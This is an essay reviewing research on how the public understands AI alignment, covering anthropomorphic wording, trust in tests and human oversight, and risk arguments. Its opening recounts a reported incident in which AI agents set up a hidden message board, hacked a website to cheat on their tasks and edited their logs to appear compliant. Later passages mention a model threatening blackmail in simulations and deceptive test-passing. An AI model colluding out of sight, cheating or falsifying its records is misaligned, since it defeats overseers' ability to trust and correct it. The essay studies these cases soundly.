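In the BBC Science Focus article *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, Santos Paulo (2026) described a July 2026 test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but over one week 1,206 of them began using a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 broke into the website of Hugging Face, an AI company, looking for information that would help them cheat on their tasks. Agents then tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules. The article's subheading includes the claim that AI models are "starting to convincingly lie on purpose".

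Altering a log after breaking the rules is evidence against the "mistake" reading. Smith and colleagues say the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone asserts, and altering the log comes close to that. It is better evidence than a false statement in a role-play. "On purpose" is therefore a defensible description, as long as the reader knows what the purpose was.

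The detail most likely to get lost is whose goals the models were pursuing. In July, Axios had reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents suggested that the models stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. Santos Paulo does mention that the agents were cheating on set tasks, but surrounds this with talk of a "community", a "conspiracy" and agents that would stop at nothing to reach "their end goal". A reader could easily conclude that the agents wanted something for themselves. That reader would then expect trouble from a rebellious system and might overlook an obedient one that breaks rules to finish its work.

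The headline also obscures how many agents were involved. It puts all 1,206 next to the word "conspiracy", although by the article's own figures some 500 of them took no part in the break-in. The opening account omits how many altered their logs. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report such numbers with any striking anecdote, along with the circumstances in which the behaviour occurred. They found similar gaps in retellings of an older story, in which GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a picture puzzle. Those retellings often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model.

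Popular journalism can preserve the distinction between being able to deceive and having a drive to do it. In Marketplace's radio interview *AI is learning how to lie*, the researcher Hagendorff described telling language models to stop a burglar from stealing and leaving them to work out a deceptive strategy themselves. The interviewer then pointed out that this ability is not the same as a drive to deceive.

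## Do people assume that a capable, tested and supervised AI is a safe one?

The difference between an ability and a drive matters for good behaviour as well as for deception. An AI system could work out what people consider right without having any tendency to do it. Alignment researchers often generalise this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If they are right, making a system cleverer won't by itself make it kinder. A listener who assumes otherwise may follow the whole coin story and still conclude that a cleverer agent would have gone for the coin.

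### Do people expect a cleverer AI to be kinder?

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, looked for this assumption in nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly in Britain. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting the data. In an early pilot study, participants expected an AI system described as good at vaccine research to be more moral than one described as bad at it. But a system that helps to develop vaccines already sounds benevolent, so in later studies the researchers described a system's intelligence without saying what the system did with it.

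The main studies were about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. In one, 695 participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI either extremely high or very low in intelligence, then judged how moral, trustworthy and dangerous he or it would be on scales from 1 to 7. People expected the more intelligent man or machine to be more moral. Intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the morality ratings that other factors didn't explain. In the next study, participants rated a very unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that made him or it far more intelligent. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

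People could reasonably expect a clever machine to know more about right and wrong, and these ratings might reflect only that, so Myers and Everett measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was wrong. Moral motivation covered concern about avoiding harm, wanting to help others, and fairness. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they may be, which doesn't imply that the goals are good. Participants still expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about doing right.

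In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much a sudden increase in intelligence would change each trait. The table shows the average expected change divided by how much the answers varied, so zero means people expected no change on average.

| Trait | Expected change in OmegaAI | Expected change in Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
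| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People thus expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Someone can hold both views by thinking that a powerful system means well but could do more damage if something went wrong. The results on danger were less consistent than those on trust. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two, with no clear change in the other three. In the last study, people who expected a larger gain in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger. Myers and Everett suggest that belief in a machine's good motives may partly offset fear of its power. An audience that worries about powerful AI may therefore still assume that power and good intentions go together.

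It is debatable how wrong that assumption is. Myers and Everett accept that among the AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this to deliberate safety training, which companies could cut back under competitive pressure. The pattern also depends on what researchers measure, and Ren and colleagues found the opposite when they tested for lying. Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis altogether. Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some modern philosophers hold that anyone who recognizes a moral reason must feel some pull to act on it.

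The studies also allow a milder interpretation. Participants rated OmegaAI's morality knowing almost nothing about it except how intelligent it was. Some may have assumed that anyone able to build such a system would also take care to make it safe. The question about fairness mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which people might expect of any good calculating machine. Answering a questionnaire also has no consequences for participants, so their ratings may not show what they would do with a real system.

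### Expecting the machine to choose as we would

In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 Americans make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, for *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. To encourage accuracy, the study paid a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each of the nine choices, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose.

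People's predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so those who gave away more tended to expect the machine to give away more. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. In a follow-up, He and colleagues found that people project their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto the machine, but predict other people much more accurately.

He and colleagues show mathematically that this mistake can turn an improvement in AI into a loss for the user. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user's default choice is typically 10 units away from the best one. An AI system's choice would be 22 units away, but the user notices only half of its error, estimates it at 11 and keeps the default. Developers then reduce the system's error to 18. The user now estimates it at 9, hands over the decision and ends up worse off than before. A user who judged the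 system correctly would have kept the default both times.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make choices more like people's. But if a cautious person and a gambler each expect the same system to share their attitude to risk, at least one of them is wrong, however good the system is.

### Judging a system by the answers one has seen

People usually have seen an AI system do a few things and must guess how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make that guess. Each participant estimated the probability that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Generalization is the second estimate minus the first. For example, someone who goes from 60% to 80% on an algebra question after seeing the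 model answer a geometry question correctly has generalized by 20 percentage points.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples in all, covering 79 kinds of task. BERT became fairly good at predicting when people would revise an estimate. It predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

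People's judgments about AI can be predictable and still be wrong. In one example, people saw the model Llama-2 correctly work out which position a soccer player held after several swaps. They became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, which is often misleading. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers an explanation for this error. Many human skills depend on general mental capacities that also serve other tasks, so seeing one skill in a person is good evidence of others. People who attribute the same capacities to a chatbot may trust it with tasks nobody has tested it on, such as helping someone through a mental health crisis.

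Vafa and colleagues then compared human expectations, as modelled by BERT, with the answers of eight language models. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one. For a user who wants to be 99% sure because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 fitted worst, but only narrowly, scoring 0.379 against the best model's 0.392.

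Their argument that a better model can serve people worse doesn't depend on those scores. They compare two hypothetical models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its users learn to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. Its users see the advanced answers, trust it with all their mathematics, and get more wrong answers than users of the weaker model.

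All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind. A wrong answer in calculus is also a failure of capability, not misgeneralization, and Vafa and colleagues did not ask about goals. But an observer could make the same unwarranted inference in both cases. Someone who watched the agent collect the coin in a hundred training levels would probably expect it to go for the coin in the next one. That mistake may be harder to correct, because anyone with a textbook can check a calculus answer, but nothing the agent did in training revealed its goal.

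### The niceness exam

Some people in the field warn against trusting good test results. They compare training an AI system to be nice to giving many random programs a niceness exam and keeping the ones that score well. If people were rewarded for high scores on such an exam, some who weren't nice might still pass.

The analogy shows that a person can get a good score either by being nice or by wanting the reward, so an exam could pass the wrong candidates. But a listener's knowledge of people may suggest that it usually wouldn't. Many people are nice, so many of those who pass would be too. Most people are not very good at faking kindness, and even with a reward at stake they also care about being honest and not getting caught. A listener might reasonably conclude that clever examiners with enough time could write an exam that works. The expert still has to explain that an exam can seem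 to work long before it does, because the examiners only know about the fakers they catch.

Another objection, from optimists, is that niceness may be simpler to learn than a convincing pretence, so training would usually produce real niceness. The exam analogy can't settle this because it misdescribes training. An examiner chooses among people who are already nice or not, whereas developers adjust the same system over and over, so whether it becomes nice depends on the effect of those adjustments.

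The bigger problem for a lay audience may be that the story includes a faker. Listeners could conclude that every AI system that passes its tests and later goes wrong must have been pretending, even though the coin agent was not. The respondent who thought the street-light system was "on its best behaviour" made a similar assumption.

Another comparison, in which nobody pretends, might involve a restaurant that trains a new waiter on test diners who all happen to wear suits. The manager praises him whenever he is attentive, and he learns to be attentive to people in suits. On opening night he neglects a family in T-shirts, although he never hid anything. This comparison is also flawed, because some listeners will decide that he is a snob. Nobody appears to have tested either comparison on a lay audience. One way to test them would be to ask listeners afterwards whether a system could pass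 an honest test, conceal nothing and still do the wrong thing later.

### Tests and certificates

Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on focus groups with 35 people, held for the British government. Participants assumed that companies test AI products much as they test cars, and had little interest in how the tests worked. Most would trust an AI product if they knew that an independent expert had certified it. They were warier of uses that seemed very risky, such as self-driving cars, where many wanted to see other people use the product first.

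Americans also want someone other than the developer to check AI systems. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 43% said regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

These are sensible instincts about conflicts of interest, but even an honest, expert and independent tester would have certified the street-light system, because it passed every test. Calling for tests also doesn't show that people think tests catch everything, since someone who knows the limits of testing may want more of it.

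### What people expect from a human reviewer

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash diagnosed by AI. Each person made six choices, each between two possible clinic visits. The visits varied at random in six ways, including how accurate the AI was and whether a clinician was present, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered by itself.

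People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised the likelihood by 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital raised it by 7.8. The description said only whether a clinician was present, not what one might miss. Bracic and colleagues point out that clinicians are limited in how well they can oversee medical AI. Some respondents may also have wanted a clinician more to talk to than to check the AI.

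Accuracy mattered at least as much. An AI that matched a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over one that did worse, and one that outperformed a specialist gained 32.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 experiments of this type and found that effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 settings. But *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found that its 596 respondents in Singapore cared most about who was responsible for the decision, and they wanted it to be the doctor.

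Many patients want a person to check an AI's work even if the AI is better at the task. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports that 66.1% of 1,534 people at a breast clinic would still prefer a radiologist to review their images if AI proved more accurate.

Whether this would make them safer depends on how often the radiologist is right to overrule the machine. Suppose an AI system reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly. A radiologist who corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its correct readings lowers the total to 94. If the system had read only 80 scans correctly, a radiologist with the same success and error rates would raise the total to about 89. These invented numbers show that the same reviewer can help a weak system and slightly harm a strong one. A patient might still want the radiologist there so that a person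 is answerable for the result.

People want human involvement outside medicine too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about who should make various decisions. The share of answers favouring humans deciding without AI rose from 18% to 26%, while the share favouring AI deciding under human oversight fell from 30% to 26%. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), average trust was 3.02 for AI agents working alone, 3.43 for teams of humans and AI, and 3.41 for human workers. Adding a person seems to raise trust to about the level people give human workers.

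Trust in human oversight may be misplaced if the reviewer has no real power to intervene. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but can't exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the expertise, time, evidence or authority to say no, and pressure from the organization may lead them to approve whatever the system recommends. If a survey asks only whether people want "human oversight", researchers can't tell whether respondents are imagining this kind of reviewer or one who can stop the system.

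The surveys and choice experiments above appear to have asked for people's preferences without first explaining what a reviewer can miss. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to doing so. Some respondents read about the benefits of using AI in decisions on welfare, taxes or bail, and others read the same text with an added warning, for example that humans may not be able to fully contest the AI's decisions. The experiment measured people's sense of control, trust in government and support for using AI, but not their comprehension.

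People may be able to distinguish real from nominal oversight without much teaching. In *Balancing automation and discretion*, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. The AI decided alone for some participants and under human supervision for others, while for the rest a human decided with the AI's advice. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between these arrangements, though a sample of 43 could easily miss a difference. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but that it had to be meaningful rather than symbolic.

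## Does describing AI as a machine, a tool or a mind change the picture people form?

How much supervision people think an AI system needs depends partly on what they take it to be. Someone who thinks of it as a calculator will want to know whether its sums are right, while someone who thinks of it as a colleague may also wonder about its motives. An expert explaining alignment could say that the system calculates which words are likely to come next, that it helps people write letters, or that it understands what they want. Critics have long warned that the last sort of description misleads the public. Experiments on this have given mixed results, which depend largely on whether the researchers changed what a description claimed or only its wording.

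### Three five-minute videos

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues varied the claims people heard about large language models. In November 2024, they recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI and had no background in computer science. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, nearly the same opening and ending, and a similar passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text.

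In the machine video, the narrator explains that a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It continues "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability and picking one of the most likely, such as "beach" or "mountains". In the tool video, the narrator suggests uses for a model and gives tips on writing clear requests. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you", and credits the model with empathy and compassion. The model appears as a robot in this video and as a box in the other two.

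Everyone then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly), how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three types by which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
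|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, which here includes having intentions and holding beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, and its effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded those five. Viewers who heard that a model was caring inferred that it probably had other capacities too. The emotional ratings matter most for alignment because they cover intentions and beliefs. The video raised these ratings only slightly from a very low level, so the average viewer still doubted that language models have these capacities.

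The machine video did not lower ratings below those of the group that watched no video. Emotional ratings could hardly fall, because most people already gave scores close to 1. Cognitive ratings could have fallen much further, but it isn't clear that lower ones would have been more accurate. The cognitive items include "doing computations", which language models do, and "paying attention", a phrase the video's narrator uses to explain how a model picks up clues from a sentence. Engineers use several mental words as technical terms, so even a mechanical explanation is hard to give without them.

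Watching a video also made people more confident in their ratings. Confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7 among those who watched one and 4.47 among those who didn't, even though the three videos gave very different accounts of the same technology. An audience's greater confidence after an expert's talk is therefore poor evidence that it has understood anything. Chen and colleagues gave the machine group a four-question quiz on how models work, which would be a better measure, but the published analysis doesn't appear to use the scores.

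The companion group trusted language models' output the least, despite the common worry that people who see a mind in a machine will trust it too much. Its trust averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 in the tool group, and the other two groups fell in between. Perhaps tips on getting good results make a product sound dependable, whereas people can see it as a kind friend without expecting it to get the facts right.

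### Did the videos change what people did?

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people, so the results can't show how long the effect lasts in any one person. The companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and half its responses contained contradictions. For example, one response answered "yes" to whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then described both a complete government ban on diving there and licensed companies that run diving tours.

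Participants gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. Overall, they agreed with 85% of its consistent responses but only 62% of the contradictory ones. This drop was largest in the machine group, from 87% to 57%.

A five-minute explanation of next-word prediction thus seems to have made people more alert to responses that contradict themselves. Being alert couldn't improve their scores in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones, and anyone who rejected a response had to choose the only alternative, which was wrong half the time. Across all groups, participants got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself. Outside an experiment, a person who notices a contradiction can look up the answer, so being alert should help more.

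Using Theta also lowered people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. In the companion group, those who rated the models after working through the questions gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them first. The tool group showed a similar drop. Using an unreliable system for a few minutes can apparently reverse some of the effect of a flattering video.

People who rated the models' cognitive capacities more highly tended to follow Theta more often. This could mean that seeing more of a mind in AI leads people to rely on it, but these people may already have liked AI.

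### The same facts in different words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of articles about AI while keeping the facts the same. They gave Americans without a computing background seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Some readers got a version that described the system in human terms, and others got a plain version. To write the plain version, Hou and colleagues replaced verbs like "thinks" with verbs like "processes", or described people using a model to perform a task instead of the model performing it. For example, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" to one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

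Another 100 people read alarming articles. These were a white paper on catastrophic risks from AI, a New York Times article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 measures. The table gives the average change on three of them, each on a five-point scale.

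| Articles | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | People may lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Alarming articles | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

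Human-like wording gave much the same results as plain wording, while the alarming articles made people think worse of AI's effect on society and of safety testing.

Of these three measures, only the one about society used the same question before and after reading. The later questions about control described more extreme events, such as people being unable to turn AI systems off, which may be why agreement fell in every group. But the new questions can't explain why the alarmed readers lost confidence in safety testing, because the other four groups answered the same questions and became more confident. Agreement on the control questions fell least among the alarmed readers, so the articles may have made them more worried about control too, although Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

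### How strong is the evidence that wording doesn't matter?

An ordinary significance test can detect an effect but can't show that there is none, since a non-significant result may only mean that the study had too few participants. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = p(data | wording makes no difference) / p(data | wording makes some difference)

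For the question about society, combining the two technologies gave a Bayes factor of 8.21, so the data were about eight times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made some. How sure a reader should now be that wording makes no difference depends on what they believed before. A reader who began at 50–50 should now be about 89% sure, and one who began by thinking an effect three times as likely as no effect should be about 73% sure.

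By convention, a Bayes factor between one third and three is inconclusive, one above three is moderate evidence, and one above ten is strong evidence. In the combined results, Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence of no effect for 12 of the 13 measures and inconclusive evidence for the other, on whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For the alarming articles, by contrast, the data were about 147,000 times as probable if the articles changed people's views of AI's effect on society as if they did not. For views on safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

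A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. On the five-point scales, Hou and colleagues assumed that possible effects would center on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. That allows for quite large effects, given that even the alarming articles moved opinion on society by only 0.40. This choice favored "no difference", because a hypothesis that allows for large effects fits a small observed effect poorly. When they halved the standard deviation, the Bayes factor for the society question fell from 6.64 to 3.43 for language models, and from 5.32 to an inconclusive 2.76 for recommendation systems. The results make a large immediate effect of wording unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could matter if people encounter such language repeatedly.

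As reported, the writing task is not good evidence that alarming articles change how people write about AI. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases they used. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the alarming articles increased the number of such phrases, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. But they call a Bayes factor of 2.893 "weak" when they compare human-like with plain wording. Both are inconclusive by their own scale. The tables in their appendix leave out the writing task, so they don't show whether the mistake is in the number or in the word "strong". Even if the effect is real, readers could have been responding to either the content or the language of the alarming articles, because Hou and colleagues did not edit their wording.

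### Was the plain version harder to follow?

Hou and colleagues tested whether people understood what they read, but only to decide whose answers to keep. They asked three multiple-choice questions after each article and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. The analysis leaves out 25 of the 200 people who read about language models in human-like terms and 38 of the 200 who read the plain version.

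If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the gap is only suggestive. Hou and colleagues also removed people who turned out to have a computing background, so some of the missing people may have understood the text. The articles on recommendation systems show no such gap, with 9 people missing for the human-like version and 10 for the plain one.

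If the gap is real, avoiding human-like verbs makes a text about language models harder to follow. This is plausible, because "people use the model to summarize text" is more roundabout than "the model summarizes text". An expert who avoids every such verb might confuse some listeners without giving the rest a more accurate picture. Future experiments could easily check this by measuring reading test results as an outcome instead of using the test to screen participants.

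Of the 100 people who read the alarming articles, 97 stayed in the analysis. One question on their test asked what "goal drift" means, and the correct answer was that an AI system's objectives gradually shift away from their original purpose. It is encouraging that so many people passed, although they could miss that question and still pass. But choosing a definition from four options minutes after reading it tests recall, and doesn't show that someone could recognize goal drift in a new case.

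### Choosing between products

Wording made little difference to trust either. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two drones, with only one of each pair described in human-like language. When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, not significantly different from half.

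People did, however, prefer the human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both studies by Inie and colleagues, and the plain descriptions of drones in one of them. With so many comparisons, some differences would arise by chance.

People gave other reasons for their choices. Many considered what would happen if the product failed, and one participant trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Another chose a product that worked with numbers because "computers are better with numbers than texts", though the description had not claimed this. People already had beliefs about what computers do well, and a pitch of fewer than 80 words did not change them.

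### Claims and verbs

Audiences seem to respond more to what an expert claims about AI than to whether the expert uses human-like verbs, which would make the results from the videos and the articles fairly consistent. In the companion video, viewers heard that a language model cares about them, which is a claim about what the model is like, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the claims the same and change only the style.

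However, the two sets of researchers also asked different questions. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether AI has intentions or beliefs, and Chen and colleagues did not ask about losing control or safety testing. Human-like verbs might change how people picture AI without changing their opinions on policy, and the companion video might not have changed those opinions either. To find out, researchers would have to vary both claims and wording in one experiment and ask both sets of questions.

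Experts probably needn't worry about every "thinks" or "decides". A listener learns much the same thing whether an expert says that a model "processes" a problem or "thinks about" it. But when the subject is deception or misgeneralization, the choice of verb often affects whether the explanation is accurate. Replacing "lied" with "produced a false statement" changes the meaning, because an honest error is also a false statement. Saying that the coin agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level adds a desire to what the experiment showed.

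### What people see for themselves

Listeners also form a picture of AI from using it, and an expert's description has to compete with that picture. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that people get from fluent, responsive text, much as they see faces in ambiguous shapes.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's behavior rather than its description. In one part of the experiment, 58 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, chatted with a Google model instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of how human-like it seemed by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence made no clear difference. Trust depended more on competence,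 which added 2.3 points, than on warmth, which added 0.6.

The companion video raised ratings of human-likeness by about half a point, also on a seven-point scale. The comparison is rough because the participants differed and Kadambi and colleagues deliberately used extreme versions of the chatbot. Still, a chatbot's friendly manner may suggest a mind more strongly than a video can, and people encounter that manner every time they use a chatbot.

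In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tried to make a language model seem less like a knowledgeable person by showing people that its answers vary. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, but most chatbots display only one. The researchers showed 19 people at a university one answer from GPT-4 and ten answers to the same question, with some people seeing the single answer first and others seeing the ten first.

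The study found no significant effect on trust or on how human-like the model seemed, but with only 19 participants, it could easily have missed one. Most participants were also graduate students in computing, who are not a lay audience and saw little humanity in machines to start with.

The interviews are more informative, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Some saw ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle about which of three people had an elder brother. One of them said that if a model gives many different answers, "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the variety "very lifelike". A third participant, who had asked for advice on work and life, pointed out that a person who answers the same question ten times will also give different answers.

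When the answers agreed, one participant decided that the model "might be drawing from a reliable source or database" and trusted it for that reason. The demonstration was designed to reveal randomness, but it had strengthened the idea that a model draws on a database, which was the most popular answer in the Searchlight survey. Such a demonstration shows people how a model behaves, but an expert who uses one still has to explain why the model behaves that way.

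### Does a mechanical explanation make people dismiss the risks?

Mechanical explanations could mislead people in the other direction, into thinking that AI only predicts words and so can't pursue goals. None of these experiments tested this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7), and more confident that they could get models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). These higher ratings could be a sign of complacency, although in the second experiment the machine video made people warier of contradictory answers. We can't infer from either result what viewers would say about deception or unintended goals.

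Plain wording in the articles did not noticeably make readers complacent. In the combined results, Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that wording affected neither concern about losing control (a Bayes factor of 7.14) nor confidence in safety testing (7.96). But replacing "thinks" with "processes" is a much smaller change than telling someone that the whole system works by predicting words.

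The nearest evidence on dismissive views comes from Field's survey of AI experts. It asked about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources or staying switched on. Among experts familiar with the term, 29% believed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. All these experts knew something about how machine learning works, so that knowledge is evidently compatible with either view, at least among experts.

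The machine video also leaves out the later training, in which developers reward some outputs over others and can accidentally reward the wrong thing. Of the three videos, only the companion one mentions human feedback, and its narrator credits it with helping the model learn empathy. If some viewers of the machine video did conclude that a word predictor can't have unintended goals, the fault would lie in what the video leaves out rather than in its mechanical description.

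Explaining AI in entirely mechanical terms need not make it sound harmless. A chess program only calculates, but a player who ignores its threats for that reason will lose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes functional agency from stronger kinds that involve intentions or responsibility. An expert could use that distinction to say a system steers towards a result, as the coin agent steered towards the end of the level, without claiming that it has wishes.

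Researchers could easily test whether this works. They could show one group the machine video, a second group the same video with an extra minute on how rewards can teach a system the wrong goal, and a third group no video, then ask everyone what might go wrong with the street-light system. If more people answered "it's only software" after the machine video than after no video, that would show that mechanical explanations encourage people to dismiss the risk. If the extra minute removed the difference, experts could keep the mechanical explanation and add how rewards can teach a system the wrong goal.

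## Do arguments about AI risk leave people better informed or only more worried?

Experts who explain alignment to the public often also argue that AI is dangerous. Researchers have tested how much such arguments affect people, but they have mostly measured worry, estimates of risk or support for a policy. A useful check on each result is whether someone who had understood nothing could have given the same answers.

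People can accept the conclusion without knowing much of the reasoning. In Field's survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 33% had either never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The two groups must overlap, so at least 11% of these experts agreed while knowing little or nothing about the problem.

### One argument each

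The simplest test of single arguments is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in 2024. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one short argument, said whether they understood it, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the risk again.

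According to one argument, AI is like a new species. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI system with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. AI Impacts lists counterarguments, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them.

When AI Impacts included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the largest poll, with about 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so some of the movement didn't reflect a change of mind.

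AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain why estimates fell in one poll and rose in the other. That is plausible, but the comparison is between separate polls, one of them very small, rather than between people randomly assigned to see counterarguments or not. We also can't tell from a lower estimate what a person understood. They might have followed the species argument and reasonably become less worried after thinking about elephants and beetles, or they might have followed neither side, noticed that objections exist, and decided the whole thing is doubtful. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to see how much of the drop came from the "mere existence of a counterargument".

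The poll did ask "Do you understand this argument?", but a person who had misread it could sincerely answer yes.

### The argument about music

One of the eleven arguments in the poll was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling.

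An argument is compelling if its premises give good reason to accept its conclusion, and the use of AI in music production gives little reason to expect human extinction. People who rated the dummy argument highly must have been judging something else. Perhaps they judged whether the statements were true, since AI does help to make music. Some may have been thinking of musicians losing work, and others may have barely read it. People could have rated the real arguments in the same way, so a high rating is poor evidence that they followed the reasoning.

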